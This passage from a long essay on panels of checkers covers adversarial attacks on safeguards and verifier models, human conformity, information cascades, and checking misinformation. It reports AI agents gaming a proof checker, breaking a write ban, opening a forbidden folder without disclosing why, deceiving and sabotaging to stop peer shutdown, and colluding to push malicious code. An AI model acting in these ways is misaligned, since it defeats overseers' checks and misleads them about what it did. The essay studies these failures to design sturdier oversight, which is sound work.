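In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues defeated 13 recently published defences of various kinds, even though the developers had already tried to test them against adaptive attackers. No single strategy worked on all 13. They had to tailor each attack by hand, so an attacker would have needed similar skill or the money to hire someone who had it.

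*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) tested a newer system that looks at noisy copies of an image at several resolutions and combines predictions from different layers of one network. Under a standard set of attacks, the system still classified 62% of images correctly in one collection and 48% in another. Attacks designed for it reduced those figures to 11% and 14%. These are corrected results, because an earlier version of the evaluation had a bug that allowed alterations ten times larger than the rules permitted. Since every prediction came from the same network, the test is weaker evidence about panels of different models.

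Zhang and colleagues name some defences that have held up better, including adversarial training and *randomised smoothing*. Randomised smoothing, itself a kind of ensemble, classifies many noisy copies of an image, perhaps a thousand, and combines the answers to give a guarantee that holds with a stated probability. Such guarantees cover only some images, and only alterations up to a fixed size. The FAR AI essay *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* cites a leading system from 2022 that could guarantee the right label for 78% of images against very slight alterations. The share fell to 55% when the permitted alteration tripled, to a size people still couldn't see.

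The panels in these tests may also have been too small or too alike. *ATHENA* (2020) accepts that two or three weak defences will rarely stop every type of attack, but proposes combining many different ones, each of which may stop attacks that others miss. This proposal is reasonable, within limits, and the 21 classifiers that He and colleagues defeated don't refute it, because they were all similar networks.

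A recent test on language models suggests that a panel of checkers is weaker than separate tests of each checker would predict. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, put seven safeguards around an older open model and attacked them one at a time and all together. Six of the seven were weak. The best of those six let through 65% of harmful requests, compared with 74% for the unprotected model. Based on the separate tests, all six together should have let through 47%, but they let through 57%.

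Part of that gap is probably due to luck. The attack didn't always succeed on the same requests, even when it ran twice against the unprotected model, so some of its failures in the separate tests were due to chance, but the calculation counted them as the safeguards' successes.

The seventh safeguard was a separate AI model that classified requests and answers as safe or unsafe. By itself it let through 3%, and adding the other six made no measurable difference. But a second attack, in which an AI model kept rewriting its own requests, got past the seventh safeguard 19% of the time with a thirtieth of the search effort. Together, the seven safeguards also refused 83 of 100 harmless requests, including 23 that none had refused on its own. An operator would have done better to keep only the seventh safeguard and look for another that resisted the second attack.

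### How much access does the attacker need?

All these attackers knew a lot about the checkers. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, measured what happens as an attacker's access grows. One AI model answered a question about an image, and a second model, the verifier, judged whether the answer was right. The attacker could slightly alter the image but not the answer, and tried to make the verifier trust wrong answers and doubt correct ones.

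The table shows how often the verifier gave a correct answer a higher score than a wrong one, averaged over 12 pairings of four models. Guessing would give 50%.

| The attacker's access to the verifier | Correct answer scored higher |
| --- | --- |
| No attack | 66% |
| None, so he attacks the first model and hopes for transfer | 57% |
| Sees its yes-or-no verdicts | 60% |
| Sees its confidence scores | 48% |
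| Has a full copy | 29% |

Using a second model as a verifier helped a lot against an attacker with no access to it. On the same images, the first model was more confident in the correct answer only about 5% of the time. By this measure, seeing the verifier's yes-or-no verdicts gave the attacker no clear advantage over a transfer attack, which needs no access to the verifier, although it did let him reverse the verifier's decision on about half of the items. When he could see its scores, the verifier did slightly worse than guessing, and with a full copy he could make it favour wrong answers.

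Better verifiers took longer to defeat. When the attacker could see only the verifier's yes-or-no decisions, it needed a median of 132 queries to reverse one in the strongest pairing and 52 to 63 in weaker pairings. The decisions that survived were mostly those the verifier had made with high confidence, because a small alteration can change its score only by a limited amount. These numbers may not apply to stronger systems, because all four models were fairly small and a verifier that is right 66% of the time is a poor checker even without an attack.

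### Counting the attempts

An attacker who learns nothing from his failures can still get through by trying often enough. If each attempt is independent and a panel misses a share q of manipulations, then:

chance of at least one success in n attempts = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

For small q, the chance reaches one half after about 0.693/q attempts. The table applies this to the payment checkers, who each miss 10%.

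| Panel, each checker with a veto | Joint miss rate | Attempts for a 50% chance | Attempts for a 90% chance | Chance within five attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One checker | 10% | 7 | 22 | 41% |
| Two, correlation 0.4 | 4.6% | 15 | 49 | 21% |
| Three, common cause | 1.07% | 65 | 215 | 5.2% |
| Three, independent | 0.1% | 693 | 2,302 | 0.5% |

A common cause behind one in ten of each checker's misses cuts the attempts needed for an even chance from 693 to 65.

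Real attempts are rarely independent. If an attacker sends nearly the same forgery 65 times, every attempt may fail for the same reason. Improving the forgery after each rejection may lead to success in far fewer attempts.

A limit of five attempts keeps the attacker in the last column only if the company can tell that all five came from him. He may use new names, or he may send one forgery each to 65 companies with similar checkers, which gives him an even chance of robbing at least one of them while no company sees more than one attempt. Companies that share reports of rejected forgeries can notice the pattern.

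A limit on attempts also doesn't help if the attacker can practise elsewhere. Anyone can download an open AI model and test a message against it thousands of times before sending the finished version once. If the company's checker runs on that same model, the company's records will show only one attempt.

The defender can also use the attacker's failures as a warning. On average, the attacker is rejected about 92 times before his first success against the panel that misses 1.07%, and 999 times against the independent panel. If an alarm went off after ten rejections, he would have a 10% chance of getting through first against the panel that misses 1.07%, and a 1% chance against the independent panel.

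Rejections of honest requests make such an alarm harder to use. Three independent vetoes block 14.3% of honest requests, so an ordinary supplier would set off the alarm after about 70 invoices. The company can reduce this problem by clearing each mistaken rejection promptly and counting only those that nobody could explain.

The attacker may also be the AI system under inspection. The FAR AI essay points out that a single final check would be hard for the system to exploit, because it may not know what the check involves and can't learn by trial and error. But if the developers respond to a failed check by adjusting the training and running the check again, each round gives the system another attempt. The developers could unintentionally produce a system that passes by fooling the check.

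### What a rejection reveals

A lock with three dials of ten digits each has 1,000 possible combinations. A thief who learns only whether the lock opened may have to try all of them. If each dial clicks when it reaches the right digit, he needs at most 30 tries.

A payment system that replies "rejected: letterhead does not match" gives him the click. He can fix the letterhead, resubmit and find out what the next checker dislikes. A confidence score gives away even more, since it shows whether each change helped. A bare "no" from the whole panel is much less useful to him. (The comparison isn't exact, because changing a forgery to satisfy one checker may upset another, which doesn't happen with separate dials.)

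But silence also stops honest people from correcting their mistakes. The clerk can avoid this by ringing the supplier on the number she already has and explaining the problem. The genuine supplier then learns what went wrong, while the forger still knows only that no money came.

### Hidden, rotating and random checkers

A company could also keep its choice of checkers secret, change them regularly or draw them at random for each request. Suppose it has ten AI models and draws two, each with a veto, and that an attacker's best forgery fools six of the ten. The forgery gets past both checkers with a probability of 6/10 × 5/9, or one in three. If the company always used the same two models and the attacker knew which, he could build a forgery for that pair.

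A one-in-three chance of success is too high if the attacker can resubmit the same forgery and face a new draw, because two attempts give him a 56% chance. The company should treat a rejection as final until somebody has investigated it. Asking all ten models would always stop this forgery, but drawing two at random costs less and causes fewer false alarms. Random drawing can't stop a forgery that fools all ten.

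Adding randomness can make a defence look stronger than it is. Zhang and colleagues beat a defence that added random noise to each image, partly by averaging over many random versions to find changes that worked on most of them. Khanmohammadi and colleagues found that smoothing a model's confidence with random noise seemed to work against transferred attacks but failed, in the cases they tested, against an attack that accounted for the noise. Those attackers could run the defended system as often as they liked. An attacker who can't run the checkers himself would find averaging much slower.

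The usual objection to secrecy is that secrets leak, whether because an employee talks or because the attacker identifies the model from a few replies. The FAR AI essay also warns against relying on obscurity, because people have often managed to attack machine learning systems without seeing inside them. But the damage from a leak depends on the secret. A company that draws a new set of checkers for each request loses little when someone learns last week's draw. If its only protection is that nobody knows it uses a particular model, one leak may end that protection permanently. Before relying on a secret, the company can ask how well the panel would resist an attacker who knew everything except the next draw.

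### Is any safeguard foolproof?

In 2023, the FAR AI essay said that, as far as its authors knew, no machine learning system doing a non-trivial task had ever withstood a well-resourced attack. Even systems that were very good at their task were vulnerable. In 2022, researchers trained a program to exploit KataGo, a Go program that plays better than any human. The attacking program won 97% of its games against KataGo, after training with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

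The essay makes much the same point about ordinary software. Most major operating systems almost certainly contain flaws that would let a stranger take control remotely, but finding one is beyond most attackers. To say that no safeguard is foolproof is to say that some attack would succeed. Showing that safeguards are useless would also require showing that attacks are about as easy with them as without them, which is plainly false for operating systems. The essay is less reassuring about AI checkers, because it describes attacks on machine learning systems as often alarmingly easy.

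Raising an attacker's costs works best against people who commit many small frauds for profit. Suppose each attempt costs a forger $5 and a successful one brings in $3,000. Against one checker, he needs an average of ten attempts per success, which cost $50. Against three independent checkers, he needs 1,000 attempts, which cost $5,000, so he loses money and may well give up or pick another victim. The panel whose errors share a common cause costs him only about $470 per success, so he carries on. If AI tools cut the cost of an attempt to five cents, even the independent panel costs him only $50 per success.

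The same panel will do little to deter an attacker who wants a much larger sum, or one whose goal isn't money and who has the means to keep trying.

How much a successful attack matters depends on whether the victim can recover. The FAR AI essay would count the robustness problem as solved even if attackers could always trick AI systems into giving them 10% more in a trade, because the loss is bounded. A company that loses $3,000 can change its procedures before the next attempt. If the attacker needs only one success and nobody can undo it, the victim has no chance to adjust afterwards, so the total risk across all attempts by anyone is what matters.

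To keep an attacker's chance of at least one success below 1% over 1,000 independent attempts, a panel must miss no more than about one manipulation in 100,000. Showing this with 99% confidence would take about 460,000 tests without a miss, and the tests would have to resemble real attacks. A defender is unlikely to have such evidence for any panel that judges messages or arguments.

Making an irreversible attack harder still reduces the number of people who can attempt it, and a long series of rejections gives the defender time to find out who is responsible. But some of the protection has to come from limits that hold even when every checker is fooled. A bank can cap the amount that leaves an account each day, which limits the loss from a perfect forgery. A cap doesn't help against an act that does all its damage at once, so the defender may have to ensure that no message alone can trigger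 it, however convincing.

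## What happens when checkers influence one another?

An attacker facing three checkers may need to fool only the first if the other two hear its answer and go along with it. The same can happen when one nurse reads out a dose and the second nurse, who is supposed to check it, simply agrees.

The payment checkers show how much influence can weaken a panel. Each misses 10% of manipulations and can veto a payment, so if they judge separately, all three miss only 0.1%. If the second and third checkers hear the first one's answer, and each copies it half the time instead of looking at the request, each approves a forgery 55% of the time once the first has approved it. The panel then misses 10% × 55% × 55% = 3.0% of manipulations, about thirty times as many. Copying also cuts false alarms from 14.3% to 9.7%, so a manager who hears mainly from annoyed suppliers may think the panel has improved.

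### Why people go along with a group

In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked students which of three lines was as long as a fourth. People who did the task alone were wrong less than 1% of the time. But Asch put each student in a group of his helpers, who all gave the same wrong answer aloud in 12 of the 18 rounds. In those rounds, the students gave that answer about 37% of the time, and roughly three-quarters of them did so at least once.

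A single opponent had almost no effect. Two opponents raised the error rate to about 14% and three to about 32%, while larger groups added little.

When one helper gave the right answer, the students went along with the others only about a quarter as often. A helper who gave a different wrong answer from the rest also made it easier for students to trust their own eyes. But when a helper who had been giving the right answer joined the others partway through, the students went back to following the group in more than a quarter of their answers.

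Some of the students told Asch that they had begun to doubt their eyesight, while others knew the group was wrong but didn't want to stand out. Students conformed much less when they could write their answers privately, which suggests that embarrassment was a large part of the effect. A company can remove the embarrassment by collecting its checkers' verdicts in private, but checkers who know what everyone else has said may still doubt their own judgment.

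Asch's experiments involved trivial judgments among strangers, and a 1996 review of 133 similar experiments in 17 countries found that conformity in the United States had declined since his time. The 37% is therefore a poor guide to how often an accountant would approve a bad invoice, but the effect of an ally is relevant to any panel. A checker who objects contributes one vote and makes it easier for others to object, so an attacker gains more than one vote by keeping that person off the panel.

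Copying can also be reasonable. Suppose that checkers give their verdicts in turn, and each one's own evidence points the right way 70% of the time. If the first two both say a request is genuine, a third whose evidence points to forgery has two signs against one and should side with them. The fourth should do the same, knowing that the third would have agreed with the first two whatever its own evidence showed. Economists call this an *information cascade*. A thousand checkers may agree because of the first two, so an attacker has only to mislead whoever speaks first. About 15.5% of groups that judge in turn this way would settle on the wrong answer, whereas a majority of 101 checkers who judged separately would almost never be wrong.

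### A crowd that agrees more but is no more accurate

When a group estimates a number, guesses that are too high and too low partly cancel out. Influence can weaken this advantage too. Jan Lorenz and colleagues at ETH Zurich tested this in *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect* (2011). They asked 144 students six factual questions on subjects such as population density and crime, and paid them for accuracy. The students answered each question five times. Between rounds, some saw the average of their group of 12, some saw all 12 estimates and some saw no one else's estimates.

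When students saw other people's estimates, the range of their answers narrowed and they became more confident, but the group's combined estimate did not become more accurate.

In a made-up example, five people estimate a quantity whose true value is 600. Their guesses are 200, 300, 400, 500 and 700, with an average of 420. They see the average, and each moves halfway towards it, to 310, 360, 410, 460 and 560. The average is still 420, but the range has halved and no longer includes the true value. Someone who treated the spread of answers as a measure of uncertainty would wrongly rule out 600.

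Yet the average individual error in this example falls from 220 to 180. The psychologist Simon Farrell pointed out that individuals' estimates in the Lorenz data also became more accurate after they saw the others'. *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour* found a similar improvement in groups of six judging proportions. On a scale of 0 to 100, the median individual error was 11.9 when people answered alone, 10.0 after they had seen the group's answers and 9.8 after another round.

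Whether influence helps depends partly on whose answer matters. Someone who has to act on her own judgment will often do better after hearing from others. An organisation that already averages everyone's estimates gains nothing when people move towards that average, and it loses the warning that a wide spread would have given. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* notes that earlier studies of influence in groups found both large benefits and systematic bias.

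If most people start out wrong in the same direction, sharing estimates makes them cluster more tightly around the wrong value. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* proposes giving more weight to the people who change their estimates least after seeing other people's. They may know more than the rest, although some may only be stubborn. An attacker who learned of the rule would also have his accomplices keep their estimates unchanged.

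### A hundred agents and a shared library

AI agents influence each other through whatever they can read. In September 2026, Google DeepMind researchers published *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*, which describes how a way to cheat and warnings about it both spread through one group of agents. The researchers had set out to study how 100 agents, all running Gemini 3.1 Pro, would collaborate on 71 mathematical problems.

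A program checked each proof, and the system added every accepted proof to a shared library that the agents could read. The agents could also post on a public board and send each other private messages. Their instructions forbade cheating and said that anyone who tried it would get no credit.

According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, the agents had honestly solved 37 problems after 57 minutes, when one of them found a way to get false proofs past the checking program. The agents' shared library stored the false proofs alongside the real ones, so agents who consulted it for good techniques learned the exploit. In 27 minutes, the group had "solved" the remaining 34 problems.

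| What the agents did | Share of the 100 |
| --- | --- |
| Cheated without hesitating | 9% |
| Hesitated or refused at first, then cheated | 5% |
| Refused to cheat and raised objections | 24% |
| Never noticed the cheating | 62% |

The agents who changed their minds had evidence to go on as well as the example of others. One saw that cheats were getting credit and correctly concluded that the threat of punishment "now appears to be a bluff". Each problem also closed permanently once an agent had submitted an accepted proof. Clark (2026) describes in *Import AI 472* how some agents kept losing problems to cheats while still working on honest proofs, and eventually gave up on honesty.

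Some agents actively opposed the cheating. An agent called prover-beta examined the library, told three others privately that "we have been swindled", filed reports demanding disqualifications and stopped work in protest. Prover-rho confirmed that the trick worked but declined to use it, then posted a public warning, reported the flaw and quit. Prover-phi guessed that the exercise was a test of the agents' behaviour, and asked the organisers to cancel the cheats' credit and reopen the problems. Several agents, including some that had cheated, proposed repairs to the checking program.

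None of this stopped the cheating. The reports went to a feedback address that nobody read until the run was over. The agents had no way to dispute a proof, remove it from the library or penalise whoever had submitted it. Most of the agents had not noticed the cheating by the time there was nothing left to solve.

Of the 38 agents that knew about the trick and responded to it, 24 opposed it. A majority vote among them would have rejected the trick, but only the program's verdict counted. If any agent could have suspended a suspicious proof until somebody examined it, the first objector might have stopped the trick from spreading. But the cheats could have used the same power to suspend honest proofs, so the organisers would also have needed a quick way to settle disputes.

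The Next Web reports that the behaviour appeared again in independent runs, but the percentages may depend heavily on this one model and on the rule that closed each problem to others once it was solved. The percentages also show that copies of a model can behave very differently when they have different instructions and have seen different things.

DeepMind's researchers concluded that better checking programs would not be enough, because cheats could keep finding new flaws. They recommended penalties that increase with repeated offences and rules that the agents help to make, ideas they took from the political economist Elinor Ostrom's work on how communities manage shared resources.

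They also warned against simply cutting off communication, arguing that this "only encourages them to establish unmonitored back-channels" (quoted in The Indian Express). Clark describes a case from June 2026 in which OpenAI agents had permission to read the internet but not to write on it. They found a way to write anyway and left about 18,000 posts on an obscure German wiki, sharing answers and ways round their restrictions.

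That case shows that a ban on communication can fail, but it doesn't show that giving agents an official message board would stop them from building a secret one. DeepMind's agents used their official channels to spread a cheat. The better argument for open channels is that the objectors could detect the false proofs only because they could read the library too.

### Changing sides is more persuasive than arguing

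Laurmaa's *AI agents fall for peer group pressure* describes an experiment in which the security company Check Point tried to separate the effect of what teammates say from the effect of what they do. Laurmaa and his colleagues gave an AI agent a place on a finance team and told it not to open a certain folder. The report it had to write required a file from that folder, so an obedient agent would have to say it was stuck and ask for help. Before each step, the agent read a board of messages that the researchers had written for ten fictional teammates.

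The agent opened the restricted folder less often when teammates pressed it to do so. It opened the folder in 33% of runs when nobody tried to influence it, 9% when teammates argued that blocked work was worse than a brief look inside, 11% when they insisted that the restriction no longer applied, and 17% when one asked it to return a favour.

The result was the opposite when teammates first agreed to respect the rule, then reported that they had reconsidered and opened the folder. They gave no reasons and didn't ask the agent to do anything. In an early version, one such reversal raised the rate from 33% to 48%. In the main experiment, which had a different starting rate, more reversals had a much larger effect.

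| Teammates who changed sides | Runs in which the agent opened the folder |
| --- | --- |
| None | 44% |
| Four | 74% |
| Eight | 98% |

Laurmaa suggests that a reversal looks like a sign of new information, whereas an argument is easy to recognise as pressure. This fits the finding that the agent became more obedient to the restriction when teammates insisted that it had gone and claimed that several of them had already read the file. Hearing that others had broken the rule was not enough by itself to make the agent break it. Asch's students also responded to a reversal, giving way when an ally deserted them.

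The agent may also have drawn a sensible conclusion from false evidence. It justified opening the folder by citing an unverified message saying the restriction had been lifted. If the agent assumed each of its eight colleagues had looked into the message separately, their changes of mind would seem to confirm it. But the same people had written all eight reversals.

In more than 400 violations that followed a reversal, the agent never mentioned its teammates as a reason, and in about 90% of them it gave no explanation. Someone reading only this agent's log would have found no sign of what had influenced it.

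There are good reasons to be careful with the numbers. Check Point sells software to control AI agents, and the article recommends it. The researchers tested only one model, which they don't name, and adjusted the task beforehand so that the agent would break the rule about half the time. Such an agent is much easier to sway than one that almost always obeys. The direction of the effect is more convincing than its size, because the runs in the main experiment differed only in how many teammates reversed.

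### Warnings that don't stop the warner

An agent can recognise a manipulation and still fall for it. Techno-Science's *These AI agents spot the trap… then fall into it anyway* reports on a 16-day experiment in 2026 with 80 agents, ten in each of eight simulated worlds. The agents used several AI models and could use tools, talk to one another and store memories. The researchers hid malicious instructions in what the agents read, planted false information and exposed some agents' private memories to others. No world withstood all three attacks.

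Some agents realised that content was dangerous and warned their neighbours, but then kept interacting with it. In one case, agents stored a malicious web address in memory, and one of them used it again about 46 hours later. A test that ended on the day of the attack would have missed this.

The false information spread for a different reason. In every world that received it, some agents acted on it or published it before checking, and could then pass it to others as fact. An agent that checked later might have found several neighbours repeating it. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) studies a similar loop among agents that keep private memories and publish articles on a shared, searchable web. An agent there can forget where it got a claim, search for confirmation and find an article based on its own mistake.

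The eight worlds were built to expose weaknesses, so the results don't show how often such failures happen in ordinary use. They do show that an agent can send a warning and then not act on it. A company that counts warnings as evidence of safety should also check what the agents that sent them did next.

A group can also change how its members behave even when nobody has planted a falsehood. Euronews (2026) reported that in a separate 15-day simulation by the company Emergence AI, agents running Claude committed no crimes in a world of their own but contributed to crime in a world they shared with other models. One mixed world is too few to show how much of the difference was due to chance, but a model that checked reliably when its developer tested it alone may be less reliable when it works with different models.

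### Could AI systems collude against the people they work for?

All these agents influenced each other without any plan to deceive people. A more serious worry is that capable AI systems might agree to deceive us, which would make it pointless to use one to check another. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, thinks developers can avoid this. He made the case in a 2019 report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and adapted it in AI Prospects' *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*.

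Drexler asks what would make collusion a losing strategy even for selfish and very intelligent systems, without assuming that any of them is honest. Collusion is harder when there are many participants with different histories and opposing goals, when they can't talk freely, and when a single defector can spoil the plan.

If the systems decide independently, a deception that needs every system to stay silent is less likely to survive as the number of systems grows. Suppose that each has a 20% chance of exposing the deception. It survives 11% of the time with ten systems and 0.1% of the time with thirty. But if it needs the help of only five out of ten, it survives 99% of the time.

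Drexler argues that the conditions that disrupt collusion are easy to create, and that developers often want them for other reasons. They get better answers by having several systems compete to propose plans and others compete to find faults in them. They can limit which systems exchange messages, and they can use fixed models that don't remember earlier cases. In his proposal, AI systems suggest and criticise plans, people choose between them, specialised systems carry out the chosen plans, and separate systems monitor the work and report to people.

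Apart from its size, DeepMind's swarm had most of the features that Drexler says help collusion, so it is not a clear counterexample, even though 24 defectors out of 100 failed to stop the cheating.

| What helps collusion | What disrupts it | DeepMind's swarm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Few systems | Many systems | 100 agents |
| The plan survives some defections | One defector spoils the plan | The cheating survived 24 objectors |
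| Similar systems | Different histories and opposing goals | One model with different personas |
| Free communication | Few, limited channels | Public board, private messages and library |
| Repeated decisions that others can see | Single decisions that others can't see | Every accepted proof was visible |

The case therefore supports Drexler's list more than it weakens his conclusion. It also shows that having many agents gives little protection when the other conditions are missing.

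Hammond et al. (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, name collusion as one of three main ways in which groups of AI systems can fail, along with poor coordination and conflict. Huang, Jiang and Wang (2025), in *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, report observing it in groups of AI models. These findings show that collusion can arise without anyone arranging it. Drexler claims only that developers can prevent collusion, so refuting him would require finding it in a system built to his specification.

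A harder objection is that such a system may be difficult to build. AI models from different companies make many of the same mistakes without any contact, so they might also separately decide to deceive in the same way. The 20% chances of exposure would then no longer be independent, and thirty systems might all stay silent for the same reason. Giving the systems opposing goals should help more than buying them from different companies, if training actually produces those goals.

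Limits on communication can also fail, as the posts on the German wiki show. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes other cases, including one in which Anthropic agents coordinated while pressing the maintainer of a free software project to accept malicious code. He concludes that safety in individual agents often doesn't carry over to groups.

Drexler's original argument was about systems that answer questions, where each answer could come from a system with no memory of the last one. Many companies now want agents that remember, share files and work together for hours, because such agents are more useful for long tasks. Each of those features moves a system towards the left-hand column of the table. The disagreement is partly about engineering and partly about whether developers will accept less convenient products to reduce the risk of collusion.

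As with any veto rule, a mistaken or malicious defector can spoil a good plan as easily as a bad one. Drexler's design is least vulnerable to this problem if defectors have to produce evidence that people can test.

### When one model marks another

A critic that is protecting the system it criticises won't produce that evidence. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes experiments at the University of California's Berkeley and Santa Cruz campuses in which leading models used deception, data theft and sabotage to try to stop people from turning off other models, although nobody had told them to protect those models. The researchers call this "peer preservation".

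Many companies have begun using one AI agent to supervise another and assess its work. If the supervisor believes that a poor mark could get the other agent shut down, it may mark leniently. Unlike the favouritism that Goel and colleagues measured, this leniency would depend on the mark's possible consequences. It would also skew errors in one direction, producing few false alarms and many misses, so adding more lenient markers to a panel wouldn't cancel out the bias.

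A company can test whether a supervisor's marks depend on what happens to the agent. It gives the supervisor the same work twice, once with a note that a failing mark will lead to shutdown and once without, and compares the marks. If they differ, the company could stop telling supervisors what happens to the agents they fail, in line with Drexler's advice to keep strategically useful knowledge from systems that might collude. That may not work for long if the supervisor can guess the purpose of the assessment, as prover-phi did in DeepMind's experiment.

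### Judging first and discussing afterwards

Keeping checkers apart preserves their independence but stops them from sharing what they know. In the Fort Hood case, the two counterterrorism offices would have learned from one conversation that neither was monitoring the gunman's messages. Letting checkers talk spreads this kind of information, but it can spread errors just as quickly.

An organisation can get part of both benefits by having checkers record their verdicts and reasons before seeing anyone else's, and only then discuss them. The groups of six who judged proportions worked in this way. A second round of answers from the group added very little to the improvement from the first, so one round of discussion may often be enough. However, those participants were honest, and a discussion that includes a manipulator could do harm.

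The voting rule can limit that harm. Suppose the three payment checkers record their verdicts separately, and one rejection blocks the payment. In the discussion, anyone may change an approval to a rejection, but nobody may withdraw a rejection without new evidence from outside the group, such as a call to the supplier's number on file. This prevents a persuasive colleague from talking the only doubter into approving the payment. If the checkers start out independent and the outside evidence is sound, the panel misses at most 0.1% of manipulations, and may miss fewer if one checker's reasons alert the others.

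False alarms will probably increase, because one overly suspicious checker can alarm the rest. An attacker could also start a rumour about the supplier to stop honest payments. Requiring outside evidence also helps here, because a call that confirms the account details is a reason to let the payment through.

AI checkers need extra care because discussing one case can affect their verdicts on the next. If agents remember that their colleagues approved a certain kind of invoice, their next verdicts won't be fully independent, even if they give them separately. The operator can clear their memories between cases or use fresh copies for the first verdict, but this also erases genuine lessons. In one compromise, people choose which lessons to keep and add them to every checker's instructions, but a mistake in those instructions could then cause all the checkers to make the same error.

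Recording the first verdicts also makes influence visible. The agent in Check Point's experiment never said that its teammates had affected its decision, but if it had recorded an answer before reading the board, anyone could have compared that answer with its final decision.

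## Can people protect themselves by comparing sources and consulting others?

A company can decide which checkers record their verdicts first and which of them hold a veto, but someone reading the news at home has to rely on a search engine, her friends and whatever corrections a social media site shows her. Researchers have tested how much some of these help.

### Leaving the page

Professional fact-checkers judge unfamiliar websites well partly because they soon leave them to look elsewhere. Wineburg and McGrew (2017), in *Lateral Reading*, watched 10 fact-checkers, 10 historians and 25 Stanford undergraduates assess live websites while thinking aloud.

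In one task, fact-checkers, historians and students compared articles about bullying by two medical groups with similar names. The American Academy of Pediatrics has 64,000 members. The American College of Pediatricians, which broke away from it in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples, has perhaps 200 to 500. All ten fact-checkers judged the Academy more reliable. Five of the historians wouldn't choose between the two, and 60% of the students preferred the College.

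Most of the historians and students judged the College mainly by its own website. Seven historians mentioned the article's references as a reason to trust it. The fact-checkers left the article after about half a minute, on average, and looked up what other sites said about the College, a habit Wineburg and McGrew call *lateral reading*. In another task, all ten fact-checkers discovered that a public relations firm that lobbies for restaurants and hotels was behind a website about the minimum wage, compared with six historians and 40% of the students.

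Lateral reading works because a website's owner controls everything on the site but usually not what other people write about it. The owner can add a logo, footnotes and a bland "about us" page, but would also have to plant pages elsewhere to fool a lateral reader.

Comparing sources takes some skill. One historian searched for the name of a minimum wage website and got a page of results from the group she was investigating. A fact-checker read on a reference website that the institute running the site had no real office, then confirmed this with a radio story. Both accounts relied on the same newspaper reporter's visit, so they counted as one source, but the fact-checker now knew that someone had gone to look.

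The study was small, and journalists had already exposed both organisations. A lateral reader who investigates a new deception may find that nobody has written about it yet.

### When searching makes things worse

Searching can also make people more likely to believe a false story. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments in which Americans judged recent news articles, with or without searching online first. Professional fact-checkers rated the same articles. The table shows by how many percentage points searching changed the share of people who rated a story as true.

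| Experiment | False or misleading stories | True stories |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. New stories, separate groups | +5.7 | +7.2 |
| 2. New stories, same people before and after | +7.1 | +2.1 |
| 3. Same stories, three to six months later | +6.6 | +4.7 |
| 4. Stories about COVID-19 | +6.7 | +3.0 |
| 5. New stories, separate groups, Google required | +10.7 | +15.0 |

The increases for true stories in the second and fourth experiments could be due to chance. The first and fifth experiments give the cleanest comparison, because in the other three the same people judged each story twice and might have changed some answers without searching. In the first and fifth, searching made people more likely to believe both true and false stories. Searching did not lower belief in false stories in any of the five experiments. In the second experiment, 17.6% of the people who had correctly rejected a false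 story changed their answer to "true" after searching, while 5.8% of those who had believed it changed their answer to "false".

Aslett and colleagues think the cause is *data voids*, topics on which a search engine finds little reliable information. Mainstream outlets often ignore a false story, while unreliable ones copy it from each other, so the reader finds several pages that seem to confirm it. In the fifth experiment, a browser plug-in recorded what people typed and what Google showed them. One article claimed that the United States faced an "engineered famine". Of the searches that included that phrase, 63% returned at least one unreliable site, but none of the searches for "famine" without "engineered" did.

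People who searched for a false article's headline or web address saw an unreliable site 77% of the time, compared with 21% for other searches. The publisher had in effect chosen their second source, much as the forger would if the clerk rang the number in his email.

Searching increased belief in false stories mainly among people who saw unreliable results. People who saw only very reliable sites were about as likely to believe a false story as people who hadn't searched at all, so good results seem to have prevented the harm without making people less likely to believe false stories than if they hadn't searched. This is uncertain, because people's search terms affected the results they saw, and those who searched well may have differed in other ways.

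Other evidence is more encouraging. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, an analysis of how people verify misleading videos, 104 people trusted the videos less after searching the internet. Their searches may have gone better because they did not trust the videos much to begin with.

The fact-checkers also searched, but usually for the organisation behind a page. Searching for a claim in its author's own words tends to turn up people who repeat it. It therefore seems sensible to look up the publisher first and then search for the claim in different words, although Aslett and colleagues did not test this advice.

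### Asking a small crowd

Groups of ordinary people can come close to professional fact-checkers' judgments without doing any research. In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021), 1,128 Americans each rated 20 articles from the headline and opening lines alone. The articles came from a set of 207 that Facebook's software had flagged for checking. Three fact-checkers researched all 207.

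Allen and colleagues then averaged the ratings of small groups with equal numbers from each side of politics. When people could see who had published each article, the average ratings from groups of eight correlated at 0.58 with the fact-checkers' average, and those from groups of 22 correlated at 0.66. The fact-checkers' ratings correlated with each other at 0.62 on average, and all three agreed on an article's category only 49% of the time.

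The comparison slightly overstates the crowd's performance because it uses the average of three fact-checkers, which is steadier than any one of them. Measured against that average, a fourth fact-checker who agreed with the three as well as they agree among themselves would score about 0.72. So the crowd came close to a professional but did not quite match one.

A crowd of 26 correctly classified about 83% of the articles on which all three fact-checkers agreed, and 74% of the rest. That is impressive for people who read only a few lines, but they still misjudged about one in six of the clearer cases. A manipulator who knows that the crowd reads only headlines can also focus on making the headline plausible.

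A crowd is harder for an attacker to manipulate when the site chooses its members at random. If anyone can report an article as false, an attacker can report it from every account he owns. But a randomly chosen panel of 26 will include only one or two of his accounts on average if he owns 5% of the total.

### Requiring agreement between opponents

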